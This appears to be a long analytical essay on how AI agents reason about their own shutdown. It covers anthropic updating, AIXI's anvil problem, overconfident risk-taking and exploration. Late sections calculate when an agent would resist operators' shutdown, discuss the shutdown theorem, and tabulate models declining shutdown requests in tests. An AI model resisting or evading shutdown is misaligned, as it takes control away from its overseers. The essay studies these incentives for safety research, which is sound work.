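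A more general argument shows that ignoring survival has this fault whenever an agent maximises expected utility. Any game that might shut the agent down can be changed so that the agent keeps taking turns after a shutdown but can only do nothing, with every payoff left the same. The agent in the changed game never stops existing, so it can observe shutdown, and not having observed it is ordinary evidence. Every plan has the same consequences in both games, so the best plan must be the same too. Martin and colleagues' endless death-percept is similar, but its reward is zero, whereas the changed game keeps whatever value the original gave to shutdown.

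For example, suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to always land tails, and heads shuts the agent down. Before each toss, the agent states its probability of heads. A friend then receives up to 1,000 cookies, with fewer for a larger squared error, even if the toss shuts the agent down. After seven tails, an agent that updates on its survival puts the chance of heads at 1 in 258, while one that ignores its survival stays at 1 in 4. Before the first toss, the friend can expect about 30 fewer cookies from the second agent's forecast for the eighth toss than from the first agent's.

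Adding empty moves after shutdown doesn't change the game, even for an agent that expects a heaven or a hell. An agent that expects a hell, for example, already gives shutdown a low value in the original game, and the empty moves keep that value. Suppose the agent with the device values shutdown at −1 instead of 0. The second use is then worth 5/6 × 8.5 − 1/6, or about 6.92. This is less than the 7 it gets by stopping, so it should stop, although its credence that the device is dangerous is still one third.

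The argument assumes that the agent gives some weight to futures it doesn't survive. An agent that cared only about futures it survives would compare 8.5 with 7 and use the device twice, even if it knew that each use was 99% fatal. The argument also assumes that the agent could have made a plan before the danger, which is impossible for an agent that the event itself created.

### One price for every copy

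*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2011) offers a way to choose in such cases without first settling on SSA or SIA. Identical copies facing the same choice will decide alike, so each should choose the policy that does best when all of them follow it, using only the probabilities that an outsider would give to each possible world.

Armstrong's main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wakes only on Monday. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday and on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. Each time she wakes, her credence in tails is 1/2 under SSA and 2/3 under SIA, and she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

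If Beauty pays £x and wants to raise as much money as possible for some cause, she counts the profit twice on tails:

1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 1.5x

She should therefore pay up to 67p, as if her credence in tails were 2/3. If she cares about the average profit per awakening, the expected value is 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x, and she should pay up to 50p. In both cases she uses only the coin's 1/2 chance of landing tails, so the amounts differ only because she wants different things.

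On Sunday, Beauty can commit her later selves to a price if they remember the commitment and share her preferences. If the coin toss creates the copies and nobody existed beforehand to make a plan, Armstrong assumes that this doesn't matter, so the copies should act as if someone had made one. Selfish copies are harder to analyze because selfishness can mean different things. A copy that cares only about its own body will pay up to 67p, while one that cares about whichever version of itself exists will pay up to 50p.

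Armstrong suggests that agents who aren't identical adopt beliefs about how their decisions are linked that come true if everyone holds them. The agents also need an agreed way to divide the gains, which the theory doesn't provide. Armstrong presents the approach as a practical way to secure those gains, not as the ideal decision theory.

A lone agent has no copies, so under anthropic decision theory it should choose the best plan in advance, which for the agent with the device means using it twice. In the earlier test, where 10 or 900 of 1,000 copies survive, suppose each survivor can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the hazard was low. If the survivors care about their total profit, they should pay up to 98.9p, which matches odds of 90 to 1. If they care about the average profit per survivor, they should pay only up to 50p, as if their survival were no evidence. If the average also includes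 the copies that shut down, they should again pay up to 98.9p. Armstrong notes that changing the population in an average is closely analogous to changing the reference class in SSA.

A selfish copy that makes its plan before the test would also pay 98.9p, because it has a 90% chance of surviving to collect if the hazard is low and only a 1% chance of surviving to lose its money if the hazard is high. So for copies that existed before the danger, updating on survival changes the best action unless they have a rather unusual preference that leaves out the copies that shut down.

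An agent can also go wrong by counting its copies twice. Suppose Beauty wants the most money for her cause, uses SIA to get a credence of 2/3 in tails, and then reasons that buying one coupon means buying two if the coin landed tails. She would pay up to 80p for a coupon, but at that price her policy loses 20p on average. Causal decision theory avoids this by counting only what her present choice causes. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a result by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein that causal decision theory with credences like SIA's always permits the best advance plan when exact copies are the only complication. The paper extends this result to many cases where other agents only resemble the reasoner. But the result can fail if a tiny change in the reasoner's policy would cause a sudden jump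 in what the others do.

### Belief or preference

In one version of the gun game in *No Anthropic Evidence*, the player should quit. This version assumes that the many-worlds interpretation is true and each toss of the second coin splits the world into branches, but the gun is loaded in either all of them or none. A player who quits after the first heads survives in 1/8 of the branches by weight if the gun is loaded and 5/8 if it isn't, an average of 3/8. A player who never quits survives in almost none of the branches if the gun is loaded and all of them if it isn't, an average of about 1/2.

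If the player values survival in proportion to the weight of the branches, playing on is better. But the player might think that losing half of the remaining branches is equally bad however few remain. Being left with almost none is then so bad that the chance of keeping them all can't outweigh it, and the player should quit after the first heads. A comment on the page suggests treating the intuition that a lucky run calls for caution as a preference of this kind.

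Armstrong treats the doomsday argument similarly. In his example, humanity has an even chance of surviving to reach a total of 200 trillion people, and otherwise ends at 200 billion. One coupon pays £1 if humanity survives, and another pays £1 if an unrelated fair coin lands heads. Someone who cares about average wellbeing values the second coupon about 500 times as highly as the first, because it can pay out even if humanity ends early, and £1 adds more to the average when there are fewer people. This person still gives extinction a probability of one half, although the preference looks like a fear of extinction.

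*Anthropics* (Armstrong, 2021) concludes that SIA and SSA answer different questions. An agent that wants most of its possible copies to be right should use SIA, and one that wants its copies to be right in most possible worlds should use SSA. *Anthropic probabilities and cost functions* goes further, claiming that anthropic probabilities don't exist until someone specifies some details of the agent's preferences.

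*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* rejects this. It suggests that anthropic beliefs may rest on basic principles about evidence, and says there is no reason for them to depend on how altruistic an agent is towards others in its position. The gun game gives some support to this view, since the player who quits and the player who continues can agree that the gun has a 50% chance of being loaded. But two surviving copies that disagree about whether to use SIA or SSA can't settle it by comparing their profits until they agree whose profits count.

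## Can an agent learn that something would shut it down without trying it?

An agent that never jumps off a cliff keeps its prior odds that jumping is fatal, however long it lives. Yet most people are sure, without having tried it, that a long fall would kill them, because they know what happens to other people who fall and assume that their own bodies are similar. A learning machine could reason this way only if it counted itself among the machines it observes, and some idealised agents seem unable to do that.

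### The anvil problem

*Anvil Problem* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI would eventually drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". When AIXI calculates the best plan, it assumes that it will go on choosing in the same way at every later step, and it considers only environments that can't interfere with the calculation. It could therefore learn a great deal about anvils and computers without learning that crushing its computer would stop it from choosing anything.

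The problem is clearest when the damage spares the sensors. Suppose AIXI runs on a computer in the corner of a laboratory and sees through a camera on the ceiling. If an anvil hits the camera, AIXI can predict a black image, because the image also went black when someone covered the lens. If the anvil hits the computer instead, the camera keeps working, so a program that models the laboratory and outputs what the camera records will predict more pictures of the laboratory, with a crushed computer in the corner.

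Experience can even mislead the agent. Suppose three computers run the same copy of the agent, and any of them can take over if another fails. Anvils crush two of them, and the agent's percepts continue without a break. The agent now has what looks like good evidence that crushing its computers is harmless, but crushing the last one will shut it down.

Rob Bensinger defends Yudkowsky's view in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue in which a fictional character, Xia, proposes repairs. Xia suggests giving AIXI a scanner that reads its own transistors. Bensinger replies that AIXI could predict the scanner's output and still not believe that damage could corrupt its memories. Xia then suggests lowering the reward whenever AIXI approaches a cliff or a volcano. But this teaches AIXI what its programmers think is deadly, and AIXI may notice that the penalties stop when nobody is near the reward button.

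Xia also proposes expanding AIXI's hypotheses to include programs that halt. AIXI's mixture already contains programs that stop producing percepts, but Bensinger's objection applies to those too. A program needs an extra rule to halt when the anvil lands. That rule isn't needed to reproduce anything AIXI has experienced, so there will always be a simpler program without it.

This shows that AIXI has little reason to expect an anvil to destroy it, but not that it would drop one on itself. If the extra rule takes ten bits, the program that halts has about a thousandth of the weight of the program that continues. An agent that expects 100 units of future reward would then drop the anvil only if it expected to gain more than about 0.1 units by doing so.

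### Watching another machine

Bensinger mainly objects that AIXI cannot learn from the deaths of others. A person who sees other people die can draw a conclusion about all similar beings, including themselves. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable and AIXI is not, so no hypothesis can contain a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* makes the same point about environments containing other agents of AIXI's kind. Bensinger adds that AIXItl, a computable version with limits on the length and running time of its hypotheses, is too big to fit among its own hypotheses.

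A commenter on the dialogue suggests putting several AIXItl machines in a room with mirrors, cameras and cables that let each one read the others' percepts. Eventually, one of them might find that the shortest explanation of all these percepts treats its own machine like the rest. If someone drops an anvil on one machine and its cable then carries only garbage, the others have a reason to avoid anvils. Another commenter objects that a twin's destruction doesn't end the observer's own percepts, so it is just one more input.

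The objection is correct, but the suggestion depends on one rule for ten machines being shorter than one for nine and another for the tenth, not on the observer's percepts ending. The observer also doesn't have to simulate its twin's calculations to learn that crushed machines send no data.

A third commenter imagines an agent that runs on machines in several cities. Whenever someone destroys a machine, the agent can no longer see or act in that city. It could extrapolate that if it lost every machine, it would see nothing and achieve nothing. A reward-maximising agent treats an endless percept with zero reward exactly as it treats death, so it would act as if it believed that losing every machine would shut it down, though that isn't quite what it believes.

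An agent could learn something similar from minor damage. Xia proposes holding a magnet to one of its fuses so that the agent sees its arm slow down. Another commenter reports that Hutter expects the anvil problem not to matter in practice, because an agent can build a model of its hardware by watching itself act. These methods work best when damage has gradual effects. They would not help with the three computers, where the first two losses have no visible effect and the third is fatal.

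### Everyone but me

*Learning Russian Roulette* describes a harder problem, which even an agent that counts itself among the machines it watches would face. Someone offers you a dollar to spin the cylinder of a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers, point it at your head and pull the trigger. You remember doing this many times and surviving. You also remember many other people doing it, and about a sixth of them died each time. You have to decide whether to play again.

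Under hypothesis A, everyone has a one-in-six chance of dying in each round. Under hypothesis B, everyone else has that chance, but you are certain to survive. A starts out far more probable, but each round you survive multiplies the odds of A to B by 5/6. Watching other people doesn't change these odds, because A and B make the same predictions about them.

Suppose the robot with the button sees 600 other robots press identical buttons, and 100 of them shut down. This almost rules out the hypothesis that the buttons are harmless to everyone. It doesn't change the odds between "dangerous to everyone" and "dangerous to everyone but me", and seeing another 600 million robots press wouldn't either. If the robot then survives 50 presses of its own, the odds shift toward "everyone but me" by a factor of about 9,100. If it started out giving "everyone but me" one chance in a trillion, it would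 find the two hypotheses about equally likely after surviving 152 presses.

SSA and SIA don't help here if the agent is the only member of its reference class. Ignoring survival doesn't solve the problem either, because it leaves the odds unchanged. The problem doesn't depend on having other people to watch, since the post's author thinks a sufficient understanding of physics could replace watching them. But for any argument from physics that the agent would die, there is a rival hypothesis that physics works as usual except in this one case.

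The paper compares this with the ordinary problem of induction, the question of why the future should resemble the past. Someone who wrongly assumes that the world is regular can discover the mistake, but nobody survives to discover that they were wrong to think themselves an exception to death.

### Counting the survivors

Several commenters reply that A and B are not the only options. A player who has survived a thousand rounds should first suspect a broken gun, an empty chamber or a false memory. This is good advice, and a robot could follow it by asking an engineer to connect its button to a lamp. But the author asks us to suppose that the player has fired the gun into the air and seen it work. For every hypothesis that passes such tests, there is another that adds "but I survive for sure", and nothing the player observes can make it less likely relative to the original.

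Another commenter accepts the conclusion and counts the survivors in an example. Suppose one agent in a million is immune, for no reason that anyone could discover, and a trillion agents set out to play 152 rounds. All million immune agents survive, and about one other agent survives by luck. All the survivors believe they are immune, and only the lucky one is wrong.

This answers the objection that survivors are irrational to believe they are immune. But as with the million robots whose buttons were all dangerous, the answer holds only if the prior probability of immunity matches the true share of immune agents. If no agent is immune, the only survivor is one that got lucky, and it is wrong to believe it is immune. The post leaves open whether such exceptions are possible at all, but rejects giving them a probability of zero without a reason.

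Another reply is that a sensible agent would never play the first few rounds, so it would never collect the misleading evidence. But the agent may have had no choice, or the early rounds may have paid much more than a dollar. A stronger version is that the belief in immunity can't grow faster than a non-immune agent's chance of having survived shrinks. As with AIXI and the safe twin, an agent that isn't immune and starts with odds of a million to one against immunity has at most a one-in-a-million chance of surviving until it considers the odds even.

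Observing others cannot settle the odds between "everyone" and "everyone but me", so the prior determines them before the agent takes any risk. The prior therefore also determines how many survivals it takes to mislead the agent. An agent that began at ten to one would be misled after only 13.

### Where the prior could come from

The obvious reason for an agent to doubt that it is an exception is that a world without exceptions is simpler, but how much simpler depends on how the agent describes the world. Kosoy and Appel point out in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* that AIXI describes the world through its own percepts, so exceptions about itself are simple to describe. Although "Throwing a towel on the camera should not break physics," as they write, it takes only a few extra bits to say that everything changes once all the camera's pixels go black.

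An agent with a physical self-model describes the world first and then locates itself in it, as one machine among others. To treat itself as an exception, it has to specify which circuits in the universe are its own and how the laws of physics differ there. Kosoy and Appel estimate that this specification is about as long as the agent's own source code. At a hazard of one in six, it takes 3.8 survivals to make up for each extra bit. An exception that takes 20 extra bits to specify would therefore look as likely as not after 76 survivals, and one that takes 10,000 bits, or a little over a kilobyte of code, after about 38,000.

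A physical self-model also helps with dangers that nobody has listed. An agent that knows its program needs at least one working computer can see that the third anvil is different from the first two. Bensinger wants agents to have similar beliefs, which he calls bridge hypotheses, about which physical events produce their experiences. An agent can revise these beliefs, whereas AIXI has only a fixed rule that its experiences are the output of some program. Bensinger concedes that his proposal is still informal, so nobody can yet show that it would work better.

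Testimony is another possible source of evidence, but its value depends on what the speaker knows. An engineer who has only counted other robots would give the same warning whether or not the button is dangerous to this one, so the warning doesn't help the robot tell which is true. An engineer who has opened this robot's casing can give better evidence. Suppose a report that the button cuts the power is 19 times as likely if the button is dangerous to this robot as if it isn't. The report then multiplies the odds of danger by 19, which takes about 16 survivals to undo. But if the robot is immune for no discoverable reason, the engineer will find the same wiring and give the same report. The robot also has to assume that people who were right about things it could check are right about its shutdown, which it can't check.

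Designers can also build the knowledge in. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that some built-in knowledge of this kind is unavoidable. An agent that operators have often suspended can learn from its history that its experience has gaps. But it can't infer from these gaps that a permanent end is possible unless it already gives that idea some credence or has visited such a state before.

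Building in the right knowledge without adding false beliefs is difficult. Xia suggests deleting every hypothesis in which good rewards continue after signs of imminent death, and Bensinger answers that nobody could list every pattern of pixels that might come before a death. Xia then suggests starting AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it will fear returning there if its body is destroyed. Bensinger expects such a strong false belief to distort AIXI's other beliefs. Designers could instead give every exception a credence of exactly zero, but if that were a mistake, no evidence could correct it.

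The physical self-model seems to me the most promising of these sources, because it explains the agent's shutdown the same way it explains any other machine's, which makes an exception for the agent hard to justify. Testimony and built-in rules are more useful for particular dangers that someone already understands.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Making AIXI predict its own actions as well as its percepts brings it closer to a physical self-model. Its actions are then events in the world that need an explanation like any others. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies the most direct version, called joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's mixture to the whole history of actions and percepts.

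Joint AIXI can provably fail to learn even a trivial environment. Suppose the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step, and the environment returns the same number. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model gives to the percepts so far goes to zero, although a single short rule predicts all of them. AIXI's original mixture avoids this problem because it takes the actions as given, so the rule that percepts copy actions keeps at least its starting weight. In joint AIXI, each hypothesis also gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the actions, so some sequences of actions can distort the weights.

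The proof lets an adversary choose the actions. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce such a sequence, so Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it would fail in practice. They also prove that Solomonoff normalisation solves the problem for deterministic environments. With normalised predictions, the probability of the correct next percept goes to 1 whatever the actions are. However, the theorem covers only histories that never end, and normalisation removes the missing probability that could have represented shutdown.

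Another approach gives the agent and its hypotheses access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that consult the same oracle. A program could ask whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0 and then do the opposite, so neither answer would be right. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering such questions at random. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) suggests that such a device could let a predictor model an environment that contains the predictor. A reflective version of AIXI can therefore include its twin among its hypotheses, which Bensinger said AIXI could not do.

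Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves that a reflective predictor learns partial rules that the ordinary mixture can miss. If every second symbol copies the one before, the predictor learns this even if the other symbols follow no computable pattern. It can also learn partial rules that give only probabilities. The rule "crushed machines send no more data" is also partial, since it leaves most of the world undescribed.

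But Kusum's guarantee applies only to rules that make predictions infinitely often along the agent's history. A rule about other machines could meet this condition, but a rule about the agent's own shutdown would apply at most once. The method also divides any missing probability among the possible next symbols, so shutdown would have to appear as an explicit percept, like the death-percept of Martin and colleagues. The research group AIXI Labs still lists self-reasoning by embedded agents and the normalisation of Solomonoff's mixture as open questions.

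Infra-Bayesian physicalism departs further from AIXI. Kosoy and Appel define hypotheses about the physical world and the results of computations, then use a mathematical operation to work out which computations that world runs. The agent is itself a computation, and it doesn't assume that the world runs it. A world in which an anvil has crushed every computer that runs the agent is an ordinary hypothesis, and the agent's shutdown is a fact about that world.

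In this framework, an agent that cares only about its own experiences must treat death as the worst possible outcome, and extra copies of itself can never make things worse. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy calls the conflict between these requirements and human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. Kosoy and Appel consider the response that "Every death is the agent's first death", so an agent with an open-minded prior always leaves some probability for an afterlife. If so, even a physical self-model doesn't make an agent certain that it can die.

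### Learning from episodes that end

Ordinary reinforcement learning often avoids these difficulties because training continues after each fall into the pit and adjusts the policy, the rule the program uses to choose its actions. *Trial without Error* (2017) notes that researchers who train programs on Atari games don't care if the programs die millions of times.

Many training methods estimate the value of each situation, then adjust the estimate towards a target:

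target = reward + discount × c × (estimated value of the next situation)

Here c is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it has truly ended. Suppose a walking robot earns a reward of 1 per step and the discount is 0.99, so walking forever is worth 100. A step that keeps it upright has a target of 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, while a step into a pit has a target of 1. After enough falls, the policy avoids the pit, even though no robot that fell learned from its own fall.

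The process can apply one robot's fall to all the others because it trains a single policy for all of them. If the policy's inputs don't identify the robot it is controlling, it can't treat one robot as an exception. If they include a serial number, it could learn a separate hazard for each robot, and every robot still running would have no falls on its record. The prior here comes from the policy's design rather than from anything the robots observe.

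Some training environments also keep sending percepts to dead agents. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), a player that dies early continues to receive observations, which indicate that it is dead, until every other player has died. The environment replaces all its actions with doing nothing, so the policy can learn directly that a dead player achieves nothing more. The paper warns that players who live longer might get more training data and pull further ahead, but its 100-million-step experiments did not show this.

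The method depends on someone labelling the endings correctly. Training episodes often stop at a time limit, which is 1,000 steps by default in some popular walking simulators, according to *Learning to Locomote* (2020). A robot that is walking well at step 1,000 hasn't died. If the process sets c to 0 anyway, the target for that step drops from 100 to 1, and the policy learns that good walking is sometimes nearly worthless. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends keeping the estimated value of the situation the robot had reached, which means setting c to 1. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this correction raised total reward by about 10% to 20%.

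The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If programmers label a fatal fall as a time limit, the training process estimates future reward that the robot won't receive. No data follows the fall, so no later step can correct that estimate. The episode's data stops at both deaths and time limits, and the training process can't always distinguish them, so programmers have to label which endings are deaths.

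### When the training process stops too

This solution fails if the event also shuts down the training process. In the "perilous" environment, action 2 gives more reward than action 1 but ends the interaction half the time. Suppose each ending also crashes the computer running the training, and the crash erases the record of the step that caused it. Engineers restart the process from its last saved state and never investigate.

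Every recorded use of action 2 now shows a reward of 2 and a next step, so the process ranks the risky policy above the safe one. Solomonoff normalisation produced the same error through a choice of formula, but here the cause is missing data. More training wouldn't help, because every new crash would also erase its own record.

The engineers are still there after a crash, so they could fix this by logging crashes on a separate computer. But an event that destroyed that computer and killed the engineers would leave no record with anyone who could change the policy. For such an event, the training process is in the same position as the robot with the button.

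In *Trial without Error*, a person watches the program and blocks dangerous actions before they take effect, so the program can learn from the blocked actions instead of from catastrophes that must not happen even once. But it learns only about dangers that the person already recognises. The person also has to act in time, which can mean well before the harm occurs. In the Atari game Pong, for example, a player's critical mistake can come hundreds of frames before the lost point.

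## What goes wrong when an agent is too sure it will persist?

An agent that is too confident of surviving takes risks it would otherwise avoid. If it survives them, it becomes more confident and takes more risks.

### From exposure to confidence and back

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at every step. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but the agent is 99% sure that each use has a 50% chance of shutting it down. It assigns the other 1% to the hypothesis that action 2 is harmless. As in the perilous environment, rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

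Always taking action 1 is worth 1. Always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 if the hazard is real and 2 if it isn't. If the agent's credence in the hazard is p, then

value of always taking action 2 = p × 2/3 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − 4p/3

The expected value of action 2 is more than 1 when p, the probability that it is dangerous, is below 3/4. When p is 99%, the expected value is only 0.68, so the agent takes action 1. The threshold is 3/4 rather than 1/2 because the agent loses 1/3 by taking action 2 when it is dangerous, but loses 1 by avoiding it when it is harmless. The agent therefore needs odds of at least 3 to 1 that action 2 is dangerous to avoid it.

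Left alone, the agent would take action 1 forever and stay 99% sure of the hazard. But an electrical fault might trigger action 2, or the agent might follow a rule that makes it occasionally try the action it favours less. Each time the agent survives action 2, it halves its odds on the hazard, which start at 99 to 1.

| Uses of action 2 survived | Credence in the hazard | Value of always taking action 2 | Agents still running, if the hazard is real |
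|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.68 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 96% | 0.72 | 250 |
| 4 | 86% | 0.85 | 63 |
| 5 | 76% | 0.99 | 31 |
| 6 | 61% | 1.19 | 16 |
| 8 | 28% | 1.63 | 4 |
| 10 | 9% | 1.88 | 1 |

After the sixth survival, the agent switches to action 2. If it had previously used action 2 by accident once every hundred steps, its average hazard rises from 0.5% to 50% per step. Each further survival makes the agent more confident, so it won't return to action 1 unless it observes some other sign of danger. If the hazard is real, the agent will survive one more use of action 2 on average.

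Martin and colleagues likewise conclude that the more risk AIXI survives, the more its behaviour differs from that of an agent that knows the true environment.

### When 1% is too much

The agent in the table has reasoned soundly. Suppose there are 10,000 such agents and action 2 is harmless for 100 of them, as their prior implies. If every agent takes action 2 six times, about 155 of the 9,900 for whom it is dangerous are still running, along with the 100 safe ones. The hazard is real for 61% of these survivors, which matches their credence that it is real. If all the survivors switch, the 155 lose 1/3 each and the 100 gain 1 each, for a total gain of about 48. Switching is therefore the right policy for the group, although it is a mistake for most of its members.

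If action 2 is instead dangerous for all 10,000 agents, about 156 survive six uses, and all of them lose by switching. Switching breaks even when one case in 193 is harmless. If harmless cases are rarer than that, the agents' 1% credence in safety was too high and leads the survivors to the wrong choice.

### Trying everything

Designers sometimes make an agent explore despite the danger, because an agent that never explores may miss the best way to act. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents whose expected reward is guaranteed, in every computable environment, to eventually approach the best they could get from their current position. An agent in an inescapable trap can meet this standard, because no policy would do better from there.

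Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent with the strong form of this guarantee must carry out every computable plan infinitely often from every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it stopped trying one such plan after 1,000 attempts. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the 1,001st attempt and then gives the maximum reward forever. An agent that never made that attempt would fail to learn the best policy in that environment, which would break the guarantee. The same argument applies to any finite number of attempts.

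The proof assumes that the true environment contains no such heaven, meaning that no way of acting brings near-maximal reward forever. If the agent keeps getting opportunities to do something with at least a 1% chance of destroying it, it will keep taking them, and its chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most 0.7%. With probability 1, the agent is either destroyed or eventually stops having such opportunities. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because even ordinary objects can be a means of self-destruction, so an advanced agent with no such means must have lost most of its abilities.

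Designers who demand a guarantee can expose an agent to danger even if it isn't overconfident. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter observe that one such agent, BayesExp, must take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

Reinforcement learning researchers often avoid the problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, which means it will persist and can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues warn that methods developed under this assumption may fail catastrophically where it is false.

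Another agent they discuss uses Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random in proportion to its credence and acting for a while as if it were true. Suppose the agent with actions 1 and 2 picked a new hypothesis this way at every step. At first, it would pick the harmless hypothesis and take action 2 about once in a hundred steps, and each survival would make it pick that hypothesis more often. If the hazard were real, the agent would last 134 steps on average. An agent that maximised expected reward would take action 1 forever and never be shut down.

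AIXI is not guaranteed to learn the best policy, and it may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler Bayesian agent that has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. At the start, trying the second action is worthwhile, with a value of about 0.59 against 0.5. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying. Cohen and colleagues find this reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He never tried it, though it bothered him that he could never find out.

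### Handing exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor, possibly a person, choose its actions. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that the chance of handing over control falls to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The proof requires a limit on how far ahead Mentee looks.

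Mentee gives up the guarantee of finding the best policy. If action 2 is harmless but the mentor never uses it, a Mentee that starts out 99% sure the action is hazardous will never find out that it is harmless.

Mentee isn't guaranteed to be safe either. Its mentor must reliably avoid the danger, and when Mentee isn't exploring, it acts on its own beliefs. If it gave the hazard only a 50% probability, it would start using action 2 whenever it was in control, however careful its mentor was.

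Each cell of a 10 × 10 test grid had a one-in-five chance of containing a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than three agents built to explore fully, and it handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. However, a trapped agent kept receiving a reward of −30, so it could observe its mistake, unlike an agent that has been shut down.

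*Trial without Error* instead has a person block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better if the person can recognise the danger in time. But a person may avoid a complicated, unfamiliar sequence of actions without realising it is deadly, and Mentee can benefit from that habit too.

### A fear that never gets tested

An agent can also stay wrongly convinced forever that an action would end its future. Leike and Hutter show how to make AIXI believe this about departing from any computable policy, however bad. They add an environment to AIXI's mixture that behaves like the rest of the mixture while AIXI follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once AIXI departs from it. They call this hell, but a reward-maximising agent treats it the same as shutdown.

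Suppose this extra environment gets about 99% of the weight. While AIXI follows the policy, every percept is equally likely with or without the threat, so its credence that the threat is real stays at about 99%. It will depart from the policy only if it expects the policy to earn less than about 1% of the maximum reward. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic. In one of their examples, AIXI earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly, but the prior keeps it following a policy that gets only every third bit right. It averages one third of a point per bit, while random guessing would average one half.

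They regard the programming languages that produce such priors as unnatural, but an ordinary prior can have a similar effect. The agent with actions 1 and 2 never chooses action 2 on its own, so if action 2 is harmless, the agent earns 1 per step forever instead of 2. By the agent's own reckoning, this loss is three times as large as the loss from taking action 2 when it is dangerous. But an overly cautious agent is still running, so someone else can give it better evidence or change its program.

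*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends countering dogmatism with extra exploration, such as Thompson sampling. This would correct a false belief that action 2 causes shutdown, but if the belief is true, exploring would shut the agent down after 134 steps on average. The agent can't safely test the belief by exploring, so it needs other evidence to decide whether to explore.

### How far ahead to plan

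Confidence in persistence affects an agent's plans even when none of its actions is dangerous. Suppose a robot can deliver 10 parts now, or spend ten steps building a tool and then deliver 30 if it is still running. Building the tool is better if the robot's chance of surviving ten steps is more than one third. With a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, its chance of surviving is 90%, so it should build the tool, but at 20% per step its chance falls to 11% and it should deliver the 10 parts now.

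A robot that starts with a uniform prior over hazards and has survived n times puts this chance at (n + 1)/(n + 11). It would be indifferent after four survivals and would wait after five. An overconfident robot will start long projects that it is unlikely to finish, while one that is too pessimistic will keep settling for small, quick gains.

Expecting an early shutdown can also make an agent reckless. If action 2 is the only danger, a patient agent that gives each step 99% as much weight as the one before takes it when its credence in the hazard is below about 50%. If the agent also expects a 50% chance of shutdown at every step, whatever it does, the threshold rises to about 75% because it has less future to lose. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about its next reward as "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". Such an agent would take action 2 even at 99%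 credence, since the action would be worth 1.01.

### Reasons to resist

An agent's confidence that it will persist could make it more or less likely to resist shutdown, depending on what it is confident about. Suppose operators are about to shut down an agent that receives a reward of 1 per step. Resisting would reduce its total reward by 20 and has a 40% chance of working. If the agent expects to run for only 10 more steps after resisting successfully, it would gain 4 on average, which is less than the 20 it would lose, so it doesn't resist. If a long survival record has convinced it that it would run for 100 more steps, the average gain is 40, so it resists. But if it is sure it will keep running whether or not it resists, it has nothing to gain from resisting.

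An agent has the most reason to resist shutdown when it expects to be shut down unless it acts, thinks acting will work, and expects a long future afterwards. Designs that make an agent indifferent to shutdown are meant to remove this incentive whatever the agent believes.

Thorstad discusses a related theorem by Thornley. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if its shutdown button isn't pressed will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. In response to broader arguments of this kind, Thorstad argues that staying on may help with one of an agent's goals but conflict with others, such as respecting what people want. So even an agent that is sure it has a long future may prefer to shut down.

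### What current models do

*ShutdownMod* (October 2026) ran 63,000 of its shutdown tests on seven models. It gave the agents a way to check that a request came from an authorised operator. The table gives the share of responses that did not comply and the most common reasons, as percentages of the non-compliant responses.

| Source of the tasks | Did not comply | Task comes first | Request seems suspicious | Nearly finished | No reason given |
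|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 0.8% | 12.0% | 7.8% | 14.4% | 52.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 3.6% | 22.0% | 38.6% | 5.4% | 23.9% |
| SWE-chat (developers' conversations) | 1.4% | 25.8% | 20.7% | 8.0% | 9.1% |

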